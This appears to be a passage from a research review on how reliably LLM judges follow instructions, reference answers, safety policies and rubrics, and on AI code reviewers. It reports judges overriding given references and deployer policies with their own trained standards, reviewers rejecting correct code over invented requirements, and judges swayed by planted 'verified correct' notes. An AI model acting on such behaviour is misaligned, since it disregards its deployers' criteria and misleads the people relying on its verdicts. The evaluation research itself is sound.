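Weaker judges remain unreliable. Ba and colleagues had five open models vote on each pair by giving a single letter, and the majority was wrong 37% of the time. One item asks for an eight-character password and offers one with ten characters and one with eight. Both look like passwords, so a judge needs the instruction to choose between them. The panel's confidence did little to reveal its errors. Among pairs where average confidence was at least 80%, the best of five risk scores separated wrong verdicts from right ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.539. Ba and colleagues varied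 the order of the answers and the wording of the criteria but never the task, so their results measure reliability but can't show how many errors came from neglecting the instruction. Small judges tuned for the job do only somewhat better. In *VERA* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge with periodic updating reached 70.2% accuracy on the adversarial pairs, compared with 57.1% for the stronger baseline.

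A judge's accuracy can also depend on how the question is presented. Clef, an open model that returns a verdict without writing any text, got 64.0% of LLMBar right when it chose between two outputs, and 81.1% when it checked each output alone against a list of yes-or-no questions, some of them written for that task. The strongest models of this type gained nothing from the list.

Outputs in LLMBar differ in polish as well as in whether they follow the instruction. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) removed most of the difference in polish by taking all the responses to an instruction from one model and discarding pairs that differed markedly in style or writing quality. People checked each response against each of the instruction's constraints, about five on average. A response counted as better than another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more.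 Judges then had to rank about seven responses per instruction.

A judge that ignored the instruction should have a rank correlation close to 0 with the human ranking. Among the models, Gemini-3-Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.609, and GPT-5.1 reached 0.525, compared with 0.755 for people. No dedicated reward model exceeded 0.2, so on this test they came close to ignoring the instruction.

The general models mostly failed by overlooking violations. Gemini-3-Pro's F1 score was 0.91 for constraints that a response met and 0.68 for constraints it broke. People also scored lower on violations, with 0.74 compared with 0.92 for met constraints, partly because only a quarter of the constraints were broken. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.25 on violations. In this part of the test, the judge had a list of the constraints and marked each one separately, so it couldn't have lost track of a requirement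 in a long prompt. Its errors are therefore better described as failures to check the response than as failures to read the task.

### Grading against a wrong reference

Comparing an answer with a reference should be easier than comparing it with a task, because the judge only has to decide whether two statements agree. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this when the reference is false. They took questions from four datasets (NaturalQuestions-Open, PopQA, SciQ and FreshQA) and replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. Random swaps used another answer of the same type from the dataset, such as someone called Joyce John II in place of the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. Plausible swaps used a reasonable but wrong answer generated by GPT-5, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

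Each question came with two candidate answers, one matching the true reference and the other matching the false reference. The judge had to accept the candidate that agreed with the reference it was given and reject the other. The table shows results for six of the 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random swaps.

| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, wrong reference | Minimum share of verdicts that changed correctly |
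|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 32% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 93% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. A judge that ignored the reference would give each candidate the same verdict both times. That verdict would be right under one reference and wrong under the other, so the two accuracies would add up to 100%. Any excess over 100% is the minimum share of verdicts that changed as they should. By this measure, even the weakest judges in the table used the reference to some extent.

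Lee and colleagues write that all judges lose substantial accuracy, but GPT-5, the strongest model tested, lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. The loss was severe in judges that answered without reasoning, including some large ones. Reasoning cut Qwen3-30B's loss on SciQ from 49 points to 14. Size alone did not help; on NaturalQuestions-Open, for example, Qwen-2.5-32B was more vulnerable than the 7-billion-parameter version.

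Several results are consistent with the failure coming from judges trusting their own knowledge over the reference, and doing so more when they are surer that the reference is wrong. Judges usually went wrong by rejecting an answer that matched the false reference. They lost more points when the false reference was random than when it was plausible. On SciQ, GPT-4o lost 49 points with random references and 22 with plausible ones. Judges also lost more when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and less on questions whose answers change quickly.

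Disagreeing with the reference does not seem to be enough to stop a judge from following it. In another test, Lee and colleagues selected questions that the judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answers as the new references. The judges' grading accuracy was nearly the same with these references as with the true ones. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that judges grade reliably when the reference agrees with their beliefs. But the judges also followed the true references about as well, although these contradicted their own answers. Presumably they were unsure about these questions, or recognised the right answer when they saw it.

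Prompting helped only in some cases, and Lee and colleagues tested it only on GPT-4o. On SciQ with random swaps, a firmer instruction to use the reference reduced the loss from 48.7 points to 34.1. Worked examples barely changed it, at 49.2. Step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2, and taking a majority over several rounds of reasoning increased it to 65.4. With plausible swaps, however, reasoning reduced the loss on all four datasets, including from 8.4 points to 2.1 on FreshQA. Writing out the reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to overrule the reference when it was absurd.

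### When a judge may overrule the reference

Lee and colleagues hold that a judge given a reference answer should grade by it, so overruling the reference is an error even when the reference is false. Someone who runs a benchmark might disagree, because real reference answers contain mistakes, and a judge that refuses to mark a true answer wrong could keep those mistakes from distorting the result. The pattern of failures gives this objection some support. Judges overruled the reference most on settled facts and least on changing ones, which roughly matches when a well-informed grader should trust its own knowledge.

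The defence fails when the reference contains something the judge could not know. A fact may have changed since the judge's training, or the correct answer may depend on the country or on a company's internal rules. The judge can be just as confident in an outdated belief as in a correct one. The defence also fails when the question is deliberately based on a false premise, as in counterfactual test sets, because real-world knowledge is then the wrong standard.

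Even when a judge is right about the facts, its scores may be hard to use. A judge that graded purely by the truth would accept the true answer and reject the false one whatever the reference, so its accuracy with wrong references would be close to 0%. One that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o's 49.8% could come from rejecting nearly everything, or from following the reference on some questions and its own knowledge on others. Llama-3.3-70B's 36.2% means it accepted at least 28% of the true answers despite the reference, but followed the reference elsewhere. Someone who sees only "correct" or "incorrect" can't tell which standard the judge applied to a given answer. A judge that reported suspected errors in the reference separately from its grade would avoid this problem.

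Deferring to the reference is also better when whoever wrote it knows more than the judge. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one reference answer per question for JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is objectively correct. With these references, the accuracy of Kev-4B, a small decision model, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. Jev 1.14 rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, close to the 93.1% that GPT-5.6 achieved when it reasoned and judged directly.

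But a judge can check answers against the reference instead of the task. Some requests in RewardBench 2 set precise constraints on the form of the answer but have no single correct answer. When Kev-4B had to decide whether each response agreed with the reference, it chose the best of four responses for 28% of these requests, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When it used a checklist of questions about the instructions, it chose correctly for 50%.

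### Background texts and earlier messages

Many judges have to check an answer against a longer text, such as retrieved documents or an article to be summarised. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built ContextualJudgeBench to test how well judges do this. They counted a verdict as right only if the judge chose the better of two responses in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. The best judge they tested, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55%. Several generations of models have followed o1, so the figure is a poor guide to current judges.

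A judge may give a wrong verdict on such a pair because it ignored the text, misread it, or weighed faithfulness against completeness differently from the people who set the labels. Experiments that withhold the text test more directly whether the judge uses it, and in Kumar and colleagues' experiment the source document helped more than any other input in finding errors. Gemma-3-27B gave a score of 95 to an account of insulin production that did not appear in the text it was given. This looks more like the wrong-reference results, since the judge apparently relied on its own knowledge that the account was true instead of checking the text.

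Judges do not seem to have a special weakness with another kind of context, the earlier messages in a conversation. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro's rank correlation fell from 0.639 for single messages to 0.570 for conversations, but the human correlation fell by about as much, from 0.789 to 0.714, and GPT-5.1's did not fall. Very long inputs are harder for fast judges. The best of Subramanian's decision models, which return a verdict in a single pass, matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning on ordinary pairs but trailed it by 10 to 12 points on long ones.

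### Labels that should not matter

A judge that ignores an instruction or a reference may still react strongly to other text in its prompt. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) showed this by adding one invented sentence about each of two answers. One version dated the first answer 2025 and the second 1950, and another swapped only the dates. Other labels described the author as human or AI, educated or uneducated, old or young, male or female, and black or white. Six models judged 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories.

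The date labels shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points for explanations and 16 for stories. They shifted Claude 3 Haiku's rate for stories by 71 points. Describing authors as educated or uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B's choices between stories by 74 points. Gender and ethnicity had effects of at most 8 points, with no consistent direction. These are net changes, in which verdicts that switched in opposite directions cancel out, so the labels may have changed more verdicts than these figures show.

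Some of these labels are partly relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 could be out of date, so a judge unsure of the facts might reasonably prefer the newer one. That reason doesn't apply to stories, where the average effect was larger.

The judges rarely mentioned the labels in the short reasons they gave. GPT-4o never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its reasons for explanations, yet they still shifted its choices by 32 points. The response format put the chosen answer before the reason. If the judges kept to that order, they chose an answer before writing the reason, which would help explain why the reasons are a poor record of what influenced them.

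Both this study and the wrong-reference study tested GPT-4o. It often failed to grade by a reference despite instructions to do so, but often changed its choice because of a date it hadn't been told to use. Its trouble with references therefore can't come from a general insensitivity to short statements in the prompt. Models may accept a label that suggests quality more readily than a reference that contradicts a firm belief, though nobody has compared the two on the same items.

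Reasoning reduces the effect of such labels but doesn't remove it. When Jayarao and colleagues told Qwen3-4B that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, its consistency was 86.6% without reasoning and 91.8% with it. Some of the remaining changes in verdict were probably noise, because the model sampled its verdicts at random.

Frontier judges now resist open attempts at persuasion. Subramanian added a note to wrong answers with the claim that they had been verified as correct. The judges had instructions to ignore such claims, and the note reversed only 0.4% of Opus 5.5's correct verdicts and 2.3% of Haiku 5.5's. It reversed 23.3% of Jev's and, with reasoning off, 77.3% of Qwen3.5-4B's. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with the note, so it seems to have treated the note as a sign that the answer was wrong rather than ignoring it.

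Tone is harder for these judges to ignore. Subramanian also tested them on pairs in which the better answer had been rewritten to sound angry, fearful or sad. Two models checked the rewrites and found the substance of most unchanged. GPT-5.6 without reasoning kept its original verdict on only 9% of the angry rewrites, and Opus 5.5 with reasoning kept its verdict on 42% of the sad ones.

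## Do LLM judges apply the criteria they are given?

Developers give LLM judges criteria ranging from one word, such as "coherence", to a policy with dozens of rules. But a judge has already learned standards for good or safe text in training, and on ordinary material these mostly agree with the criteria. To find out whether the criteria or the learned standards determine the verdict, researchers have removed, changed and reversed the criteria, and surrounded them with other rules.

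### How much a rubric adds

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) was an early test of whether LLM judges apply the criteria they are given, using models of that time. The judges scored outputs from eight datasets, including news summaries, stories and step-by-step reasoning, that people had already rated for qualities such as fluency and surprise. One prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. Another also named the criterion, and a third also defined it and described what deserved each score.

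For comparison, the researchers used a measure that needs no instructions. A language model assigns each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how surprising the model found the whole text:

perplexity(y | x) = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

where x is the task and T is the number of tokens in output y. If every token had a probability of ¼, the perplexity would be 4, and more predictable text has a lower value. The calculation includes the task, so perplexity is independent of the criteria but not of what the user asked for.

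The table shows how closely each measure correlated with the human ratings.

| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |

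Naming the criterion raised the average correlation for these five judges and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.304 to 0.341, and giving the full rubric raised it only to 0.358. For GPT-4 Turbo, the full rubric did almost no better than the name alone. It seems the judges mainly needed to know which quality they were scoring, and then relied on their own idea of it.

Perplexity did better than prompting on criteria about how well a text reads, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44. It was nearly useless for judging whether chat replies were grounded, with a correlation of at most 0.11. Murugadoss and colleagues found that full rubrics helped most with unusual criteria, such as how engaging a story was.

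Those models are now old. The test also couldn't show whether a judge would follow a rubric that differed from its own standard of quality. Murugadoss and colleagues suggested that later work try instructions that contradict a model's own judgement.

### Changing what counts as unsafe

Alloula and colleagues did this in June 2026 with the 13 safety judges mentioned earlier, ten of them general models and three trained to classify unsafe content. The requests were in English, French, Japanese, Arabic and Korean. Annotators had recorded each request's topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the right verdict under a changed policy without new labels.

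They defined two properties as flip rates. A judge's sensitivity is the share of its verdicts that change when it receives an explanation of something in the request. Its steerability is the share that change when a new policy s′ replaces the original policy s and the requests stay the same:

steerability = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s)],

where f is the judge's verdict on request xᵢ, and the bracket counts 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they agree.

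The original policy covered five topics: misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. For most of them, it allowed neutral information and prohibited harmful content. Leaving the policy out of the prompt changed the judges' average accuracy by no more than 0.02, so the policy apparently added little to what they had learned in training.

One altered policy declared any mention of self-harm safe and any sexual content unsafe. Another declared every mention of the five topics unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. On the non-English requests, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, though the new policies required changing more than 15%. Even if every change was correct, they made at most a third of the required changes. Their accuracy fell by up to 0.15. A general sensitivity to prompt changes is an unlikely cause,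 because rewording the prompt without changing its meaning hardly affected most judges' accuracy.

The researchers then removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the requests into classes 1 and 2, with the same boundaries as before. This made little difference under the original policy, but steerability more than doubled under the altered policies. The judges must therefore have been able to apply much more of the new definitions than their safety verdicts suggested. When asked whether a request was "unsafe", they more often reverted to the boundary they had learned in training.

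The new labels may not be the only cause of the difference. The prompt with numbered classes also stated, topic by topic, which content belonged in which class, whereas the safety prompt described levels of severity and left the judge to combine them. More changes also did not always mean better verdicts. Alloula and colleagues compared the two prompts under both altered policies in five test conditions, using balanced accuracy, which gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. The numbered classes raised balanced accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons, once from 57.5% to 68.1%, and lowered it in the other two, once from 68.4% to 49.4%.

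### An absurd rule about ball sports

In another test, the policy defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe. Most judges applied it with over 95% accuracy to texts about ball games, other sports and school subjects. Judges can therefore apply a new definition of "unsafe", but they seem to have difficulty when it covers a topic on which they already have a firm boundary between safe and unsafe.

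Two of the specialised safety judges, Llama Guard and Nemotron, did much worse on the sports texts. The researchers also applied the sports rule to the ordinary non-English requests, which all counted as safe because none mentioned sport. Most judges labelled them safe, but some general models, namely the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya, got between 15% and 45% of the verdicts wrong. About 40% of these requests were unsafe under the original policy, so a judge near the top of that range may not have applied the sports rule at all.

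Alloula and colleagues suggest that developers may have made safety judges resistant to changed instructions on purpose. A filter that stopped flagging dangerous requests because its prompt mentioned football would be easy to disable. But a company that writes its own policy for such a judge may end up enforcing the policy of the lab that trained the judge.

Steerability also had no reliable correlation with accuracy, but a judge that readily followed one altered policy tended to follow the other. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least.

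The judges used explanations more readily than new policies, but mainly when they lacked the knowledge. The average F1 gain of 0.06 mentioned earlier came from the English requests, which contained slang and events from after July 2024. One open model, GPT-OSS, gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Explanations brought no consistent gain on requests in the other four languages, probably because most judges already knew the regional terms. Judges also changed their verdicts more often when a request contained rare words. As with the false reference answers in the previous section, judges were less likely to use information in the prompt when they already had a firm belief.

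### Stricter and more lenient policies

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found that judges reacted much more strongly to a change of policy. The judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether the agents had broken a safety policy. A strict version of the policy said what an agent "must not" do and counted any violation. A lenient version covered the same risks but said "should avoid" and counted only clear and significant violations.

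| Judge | Verdicts that changed from strict to lenient |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from unsafe to safe, so these judges were clearly using the policy. Rewrites that preserved the meaning changed at most about 10% of verdicts beyond the noise in repeated runs, and none beyond it for GPT-5.6-sol. These results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless rewording as to changes in meaning.

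The direction of the changes doesn't show whether the judges changed the right verdicts. A judge that became more lenient about everything would get a perfect score on direction. The benchmark has separate strict and lenient human labels, which differed for half the cases in the study's main sample. If the 200 cases in this test had the same mix, about half the verdicts should have changed. In that case, DeepSeek changed too many and Claude Haiku too few.

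Judges may accept a more lenient threshold more easily than the changes in Alloula and colleagues' study, since an agent's mistake still counts as a mistake and the judge only has to decide whether it is serious enough. But judges also resisted one policy in that study that only made the threshold stricter. Perhaps models have a less settled boundary for agents' actions than for requests about sex or self-harm. The two studies also used different judges, and nobody seems to have tested both sets of policy changes on the same judges.

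### Reversing the criterion

Reversing a criterion gives a clearer prediction than making it more lenient, because the verdict should reverse every time. In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar uses the term "criterion fidelity" for the property that verdicts should change with the meaning of the criterion but not with its wording alone. In the main test, a judge chooses between two short, true biographies of the same person that differ in one fact. For example, one mentions work on happiness and the other work on management. A rubric gives more weight to one of these facts, and its reversed version to the other. Two paraphrases of the original rubric serve as controls.

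Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly for 78.3% of the pairs under the original rubric, but for only 49.8% was it correct under all four versions of the rubric. Llama 3.1 8B's figures were 72.7% and 21.7%. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the problem, because the second counts a pair only if all four verdicts are correct. If each verdict had an independent 78.3% chance of being correct, all four would be correct only 38% of the time.

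It is more informative to look only at the pairs that a judge got right under the original rubric. When the rubric was reversed, Qwen was also right on 74.0% of these pairs and Llama on 42.9%. Qwen was right under both paraphrases on 89.6% of them and Llama on 77.5%. Both models therefore handled a change in the rubric's wording better than a change in its meaning.

A trained belief is an unlikely explanation, since training would probably not teach a model that happiness is a better topic than management. Much of the error came from answer order. For 94% of the rubric versions, Llama's choice depended on which biography came first. A stricter instruction to follow the rubric raised the share of pairs that Qwen judged correctly under all four versions to 67.0%, but lowered Llama's share to 13.2%. With that instruction, Llama chose the first biography 99.4% of the time. These are two small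 models on an artificial task, so the percentages are weak evidence about current frontier judges.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested reversed criteria on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Even when the criterion stayed the same and the judge was given one answer written to satisfy it and another written to violate it, it gave the expected opposite verdicts for only 37.7% of the pairs. So the judge may have been too weak to apply either version of a criterion. Another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, and some of these may have been faulty.

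A judge may have learned in training that 5 on a rating scale means good, as firmly as it learned what "unsafe" means. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept their descriptions. A judge that followed the descriptions should have given the same ratings as before once the scores were converted back. The paper reports that agreement did not improve in any of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and that GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop on three of the benchmarks.

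### One rule among 57

Policies for AI models often contain dozens of rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges apply a rule the same way on its own as in a long list. Six judges checked 500 exchanges between users and AI models against 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's public specification for its models, first one rule at a time in separate calls, then against the whole list.

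In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI model replied that it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Given only a rule against giving regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke that rule. With all 57 rules in the prompt, it found no violations.

Liao and colleagues convert each verdict to a number: 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation. If breaking any rule breaks the whole set, a consistent judge satisfies

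Y(whole set) = max(Y(rule 1), Y(rule 2), …, Y(rule K)).

The judges broke this condition in roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges with two rules, depending on the model, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

We would expect some of that growth just from running more checks. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of single-rule checks, independently each time. Two checks would then give at least one false alarm in 4% of exchanges, and 57 checks in 68%. The overall verdict could be right in all of those exchanges and still count as inconsistent.

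False alarms can't explain the whole effect, because the judges also assessed individual rules differently when they saw the whole list. The researchers had the judges give a verdict on each rule in the list before the overall verdict, then compared these with the verdicts from separate calls. The two differed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and in nearly all of these cases the judge was more lenient when it saw the whole list. The overall verdict almost always followed from the judge's own verdicts within the list, so the judges could combine their findings correctly, but the surrounding rules changed those findings. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* describes a similar effect, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria it assesses at the same time.

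There is no answer key to show which verdict is right, and a judge that sees a long list of rules can have good reason to be more lenient, just as lawyers interpret one provision in the light of others. Some of the largest differences were on rules of style, such as "Be creative", which a judge could apply too literally when it sees nothing else. In another exchange, an AI model told a slightly drunk user to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this broke the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but not when it had the whole list, which also contains a rule about preventing imminent harm.

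Other cases are much harder to defend. In an exchange that Liao and colleagues describe on their project page, a user asked an AI model whether their family would be better off if they died, and the model answered yes. Olmo-3-32B judged that this answer broke the rule against encouraging self-harm when given that rule alone, but not when given all 57 rules. All six judges were also less likely to find a violation of a rule against pursuing unauthorised objectives when that rule was part of the list. Liao and colleagues cite earlier work in which checking criteria separately gave better results than checking them together, which is some evidence that single-rule verdicts are more trustworthy.

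Telling judges to go through every rule made three of them more consistent, but made Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B less consistent. Training worked better when the researchers rewarded Gemma-4-31B for giving a verdict on the whole list that matched the one implied by its own single-rule verdicts. On new exchanges, its rate of inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole list but only 3.7% of its single-rule verdicts. Because this training makes the judge agree with itself, any mistakes in its single-rule verdicts would carry over to its verdict on the whole list.

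Rewriting the rules also made the same judge more consistent. An automated system revised the rules to remove ambiguities, and the two best versions stated which rules took priority and where exceptions applied. They made Gemma consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on 4.0% where it had been consistent.

### When a rubric helps

Rubrics can matter a great deal when they contain information the judge doesn't have. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that turns exams into rubrics, with model answers and points for each part. With these rubrics, small, cheap judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubrics, scores rose and the judges disagreed more.

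Nearly all the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric. This may explain much of the contrast with the results of Murugadoss and colleagues, who gave their judges definitions but no reference answers. A capable model gains little from a definition of fluency, but it may need the answer to an exam question. The exam result is therefore better evidence that judges use reference material than that they would apply an unfamiliar standard.

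Low agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge ignored its criteria, because human raters may follow conventions that nobody wrote down. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the written criterion for whether a reply is understandable excludes whether it is well formed. A judge that passed an understandable reply with broken grammar would be following the criterion, even if human raters had marked the reply down.

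### The risk of an obedient judge

Alloula and colleagues warn that judges that adapt more readily are also more vulnerable to incorrect or irrelevant information, but their own evidence is mixed. Irrelevant explanations did little harm on average. However, the judges that changed their verdicts most often after a relevant explanation also tended to change them most often after an irrelevant one, and Nemotron changed its verdicts most often in all four of these experiments. For a judge like Nemotron, a misleading explanation could reduce accuracy as much as a correct one improves it.

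Weng and colleagues found that formal details alone can affect how strictly a judge applies a policy. When they added irrelevant version numbers and notes about review committees to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Most changed from safe to unsafe, perhaps because the additions made the policy look more official. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, but it also gave different verdicts in 6.8% of comparisons between identical runs, so part of its 10.5% was probably noise.

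A steerable judge also needs to distinguish the developer's instructions from any planted in the material it is judging. Alloula and colleagues changed the policy in the judge's prompt, so their steerability scores don't measure whether a judge would also obey a false policy hidden in the output.

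## Do AI code reviewers check code against the requirement?

Papers on code usually call the task the requirement. A program can be short, tidy and free of bugs and still do something other than what the requirement asks for, as in this example:

```python
def position(items, x):
    return items.index(x)
```

Python's `index` method returns the position of the first match, counting from 0. A function that returns its result is right if the requirement is "Return the position of the first x in the list", and wrong if "last" replaces "first". For the list [5, 8, 8] and x = 8, it returns 1, while the second requirement calls for 2. The code doesn't show which one the user wanted, so a reviewer has to read the requirement. Code has an advantage over prose here, because running the function on that list shows which requirement it fails. But the test has to include a repeated x, since otherwise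 both requirements call for the same answer.

*MATCH* (2025) contains a similar case from a benchmark. The task was to return the sum of a number's digits "in binary", which meant adding the decimal digits and writing the total in binary. For 150, the digits sum to six, so the answer is 110. One program added the digits of the number's binary form instead, which gives four. ICE-Score, a method that has a language model grade code, classified this program as correct. The model may have read the requirement and interpreted it as the program did, since the wording allows both meanings.

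Tests can also be wrong, so a judge that disagrees with them is sometimes right. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues checked the 230 Java problems in the benchmark CoderEval before using them (*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, 2025). An empty function passed the tests for 9 problems, and a function that only returned a default value passed for another 17. *Veritas* (2026) reports an experiment that removed one block of changes at a time from correct software patches. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks. Tests can also be too strict. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) cites a review of the benchmark SWE-bench in which annotators flagged 61.1% of sampled tasks because their tests might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% because the problem statement was underspecified.

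### Rejecting correct programs

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models programs from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, along with their descriptions, and asked whether the code met the requirement. All the programs were correct. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of them when asked only for a verdict, 22.0% when also asked to explain it, and 11.0% when also asked to fix any faults. Between the verdict-only prompt and the prompt asking for all three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell from 78.0% to 67.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 59.1% to 53.0%.

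Every program in that study was correct, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 100%. The results can't show whether the longer prompts made the judges less accurate or only stricter. In a second study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) added a buggy version of each program and tested five models. The table shows the results on HumanEval.

| Judge | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted, verdict only | Buggy code accepted, with explanation and fix |
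|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

The longer prompt made all five judges stricter and lowered their balanced accuracy. With it, GPT-4o rejected the four buggy programs it had previously accepted, but it also rejected 120 of the 164 correct ones, up from 43. Its balanced accuracy fell from 86% to 63%, and the other judges' fell by 3 to 8 points.

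The exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the effect. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in the first study and 26.2% in the second. Asking for an explanation without a fix more than doubled GPT-4o's rejections of correct code but slightly reduced Mistral's, from 35.9% to 31.1%.

Jin and Chen attribute much of the problem to overreaching explanations. But with their longest prompt, the model has to give its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation probably didn't cause the rejection. Perhaps the request for a fix makes the model more likely to conclude that something needs fixing.

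Each correct program and its buggy version appear with the same requirement, so a judge might tell them apart from the code alone. In one buggy program, the function `count_Digit` keeps looping until the number equals 12, which would look like a mistake to anyone who saw only the function. The judges' low rates of accepting buggy programs are therefore weak evidence that they compared the code with the requirement.

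### What the judges object to

A judge can reject correct code for breaking a rule that the requirement doesn't contain. Suppose the requirement is to return the largest number in a list that is never empty. A judge that rejects a program because it crashes on an empty list is applying its own standard of robustness instead of the requirement.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that AI reviewers gave for rejecting correct programs by their main complaint. Invented requirements accounted for 14.1%, and misreadings of the real requirement for 11.7%. Complaints about style, speed or numerical precision were rare. The reviewers therefore rarely substituted general good practice for the requirement, at least when judging whether short functions worked.

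It had more influence where documentation was part of the work. *DevBench* (2026) examines 50 cases in which a judge scored work higher or lower than human raters did. In 13 of the 19 cases where the score was too low, the judge penalised terse but accurate comments, for example for leaving out optional tags. In 19 of the 31 cases where it was too high, the code was well formed and plausible but contained a subtle logical error.

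The most common complaint in Jin and Chen's data, at 48.2%, was that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 13.2% alleged mistakes at boundaries, such as using "less than" instead of "at most". These judges may have understood the requirement but failed to follow the code. Crupi and colleagues inspected a sample of mistaken rejections by eight older models and attributed 33% to hallucination, where the judge criticised statements that were not in the function or said that it lacked features it had. They attributed another 19% to misunderstanding the code. *JudgeBench* (2024) also found that models solved coding problems more often than they picked the correct solution from two, which suggests that understanding the requirement was not the main difficulty.

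Demanding proof is one way to expose a reviewer's unfounded complaints. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the judge must support most kinds of rejection with a small program that generates an input on which the code fails. The input must satisfy the problem's constraints, so an empty list does not count if the requirement rules it out.

In their first study, Jin and Chen changed the prompt instead. When GPT-4o described the requirement, then described what the code did, and then compared the two, it accepted 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 52.4%. Having it list the requirement's obligations and check each one raised acceptance from 52.4% to 72.0% on HumanEval but lowered it from 63.7% to 48.3% on MBPP. These tests again used only correct programs, so some of the gains may come from leniency.

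The second study ran both the original program and the judge's proposed fix on tests, and overturned the rejection if the original worked. Across the five judges, this cut the average rejection rate for correct HumanEval programs from 54.8% to 16.3%. But the method uses the benchmark's own tests, and a developer who already has good tests needs a judge much less.

### Changes that should not matter

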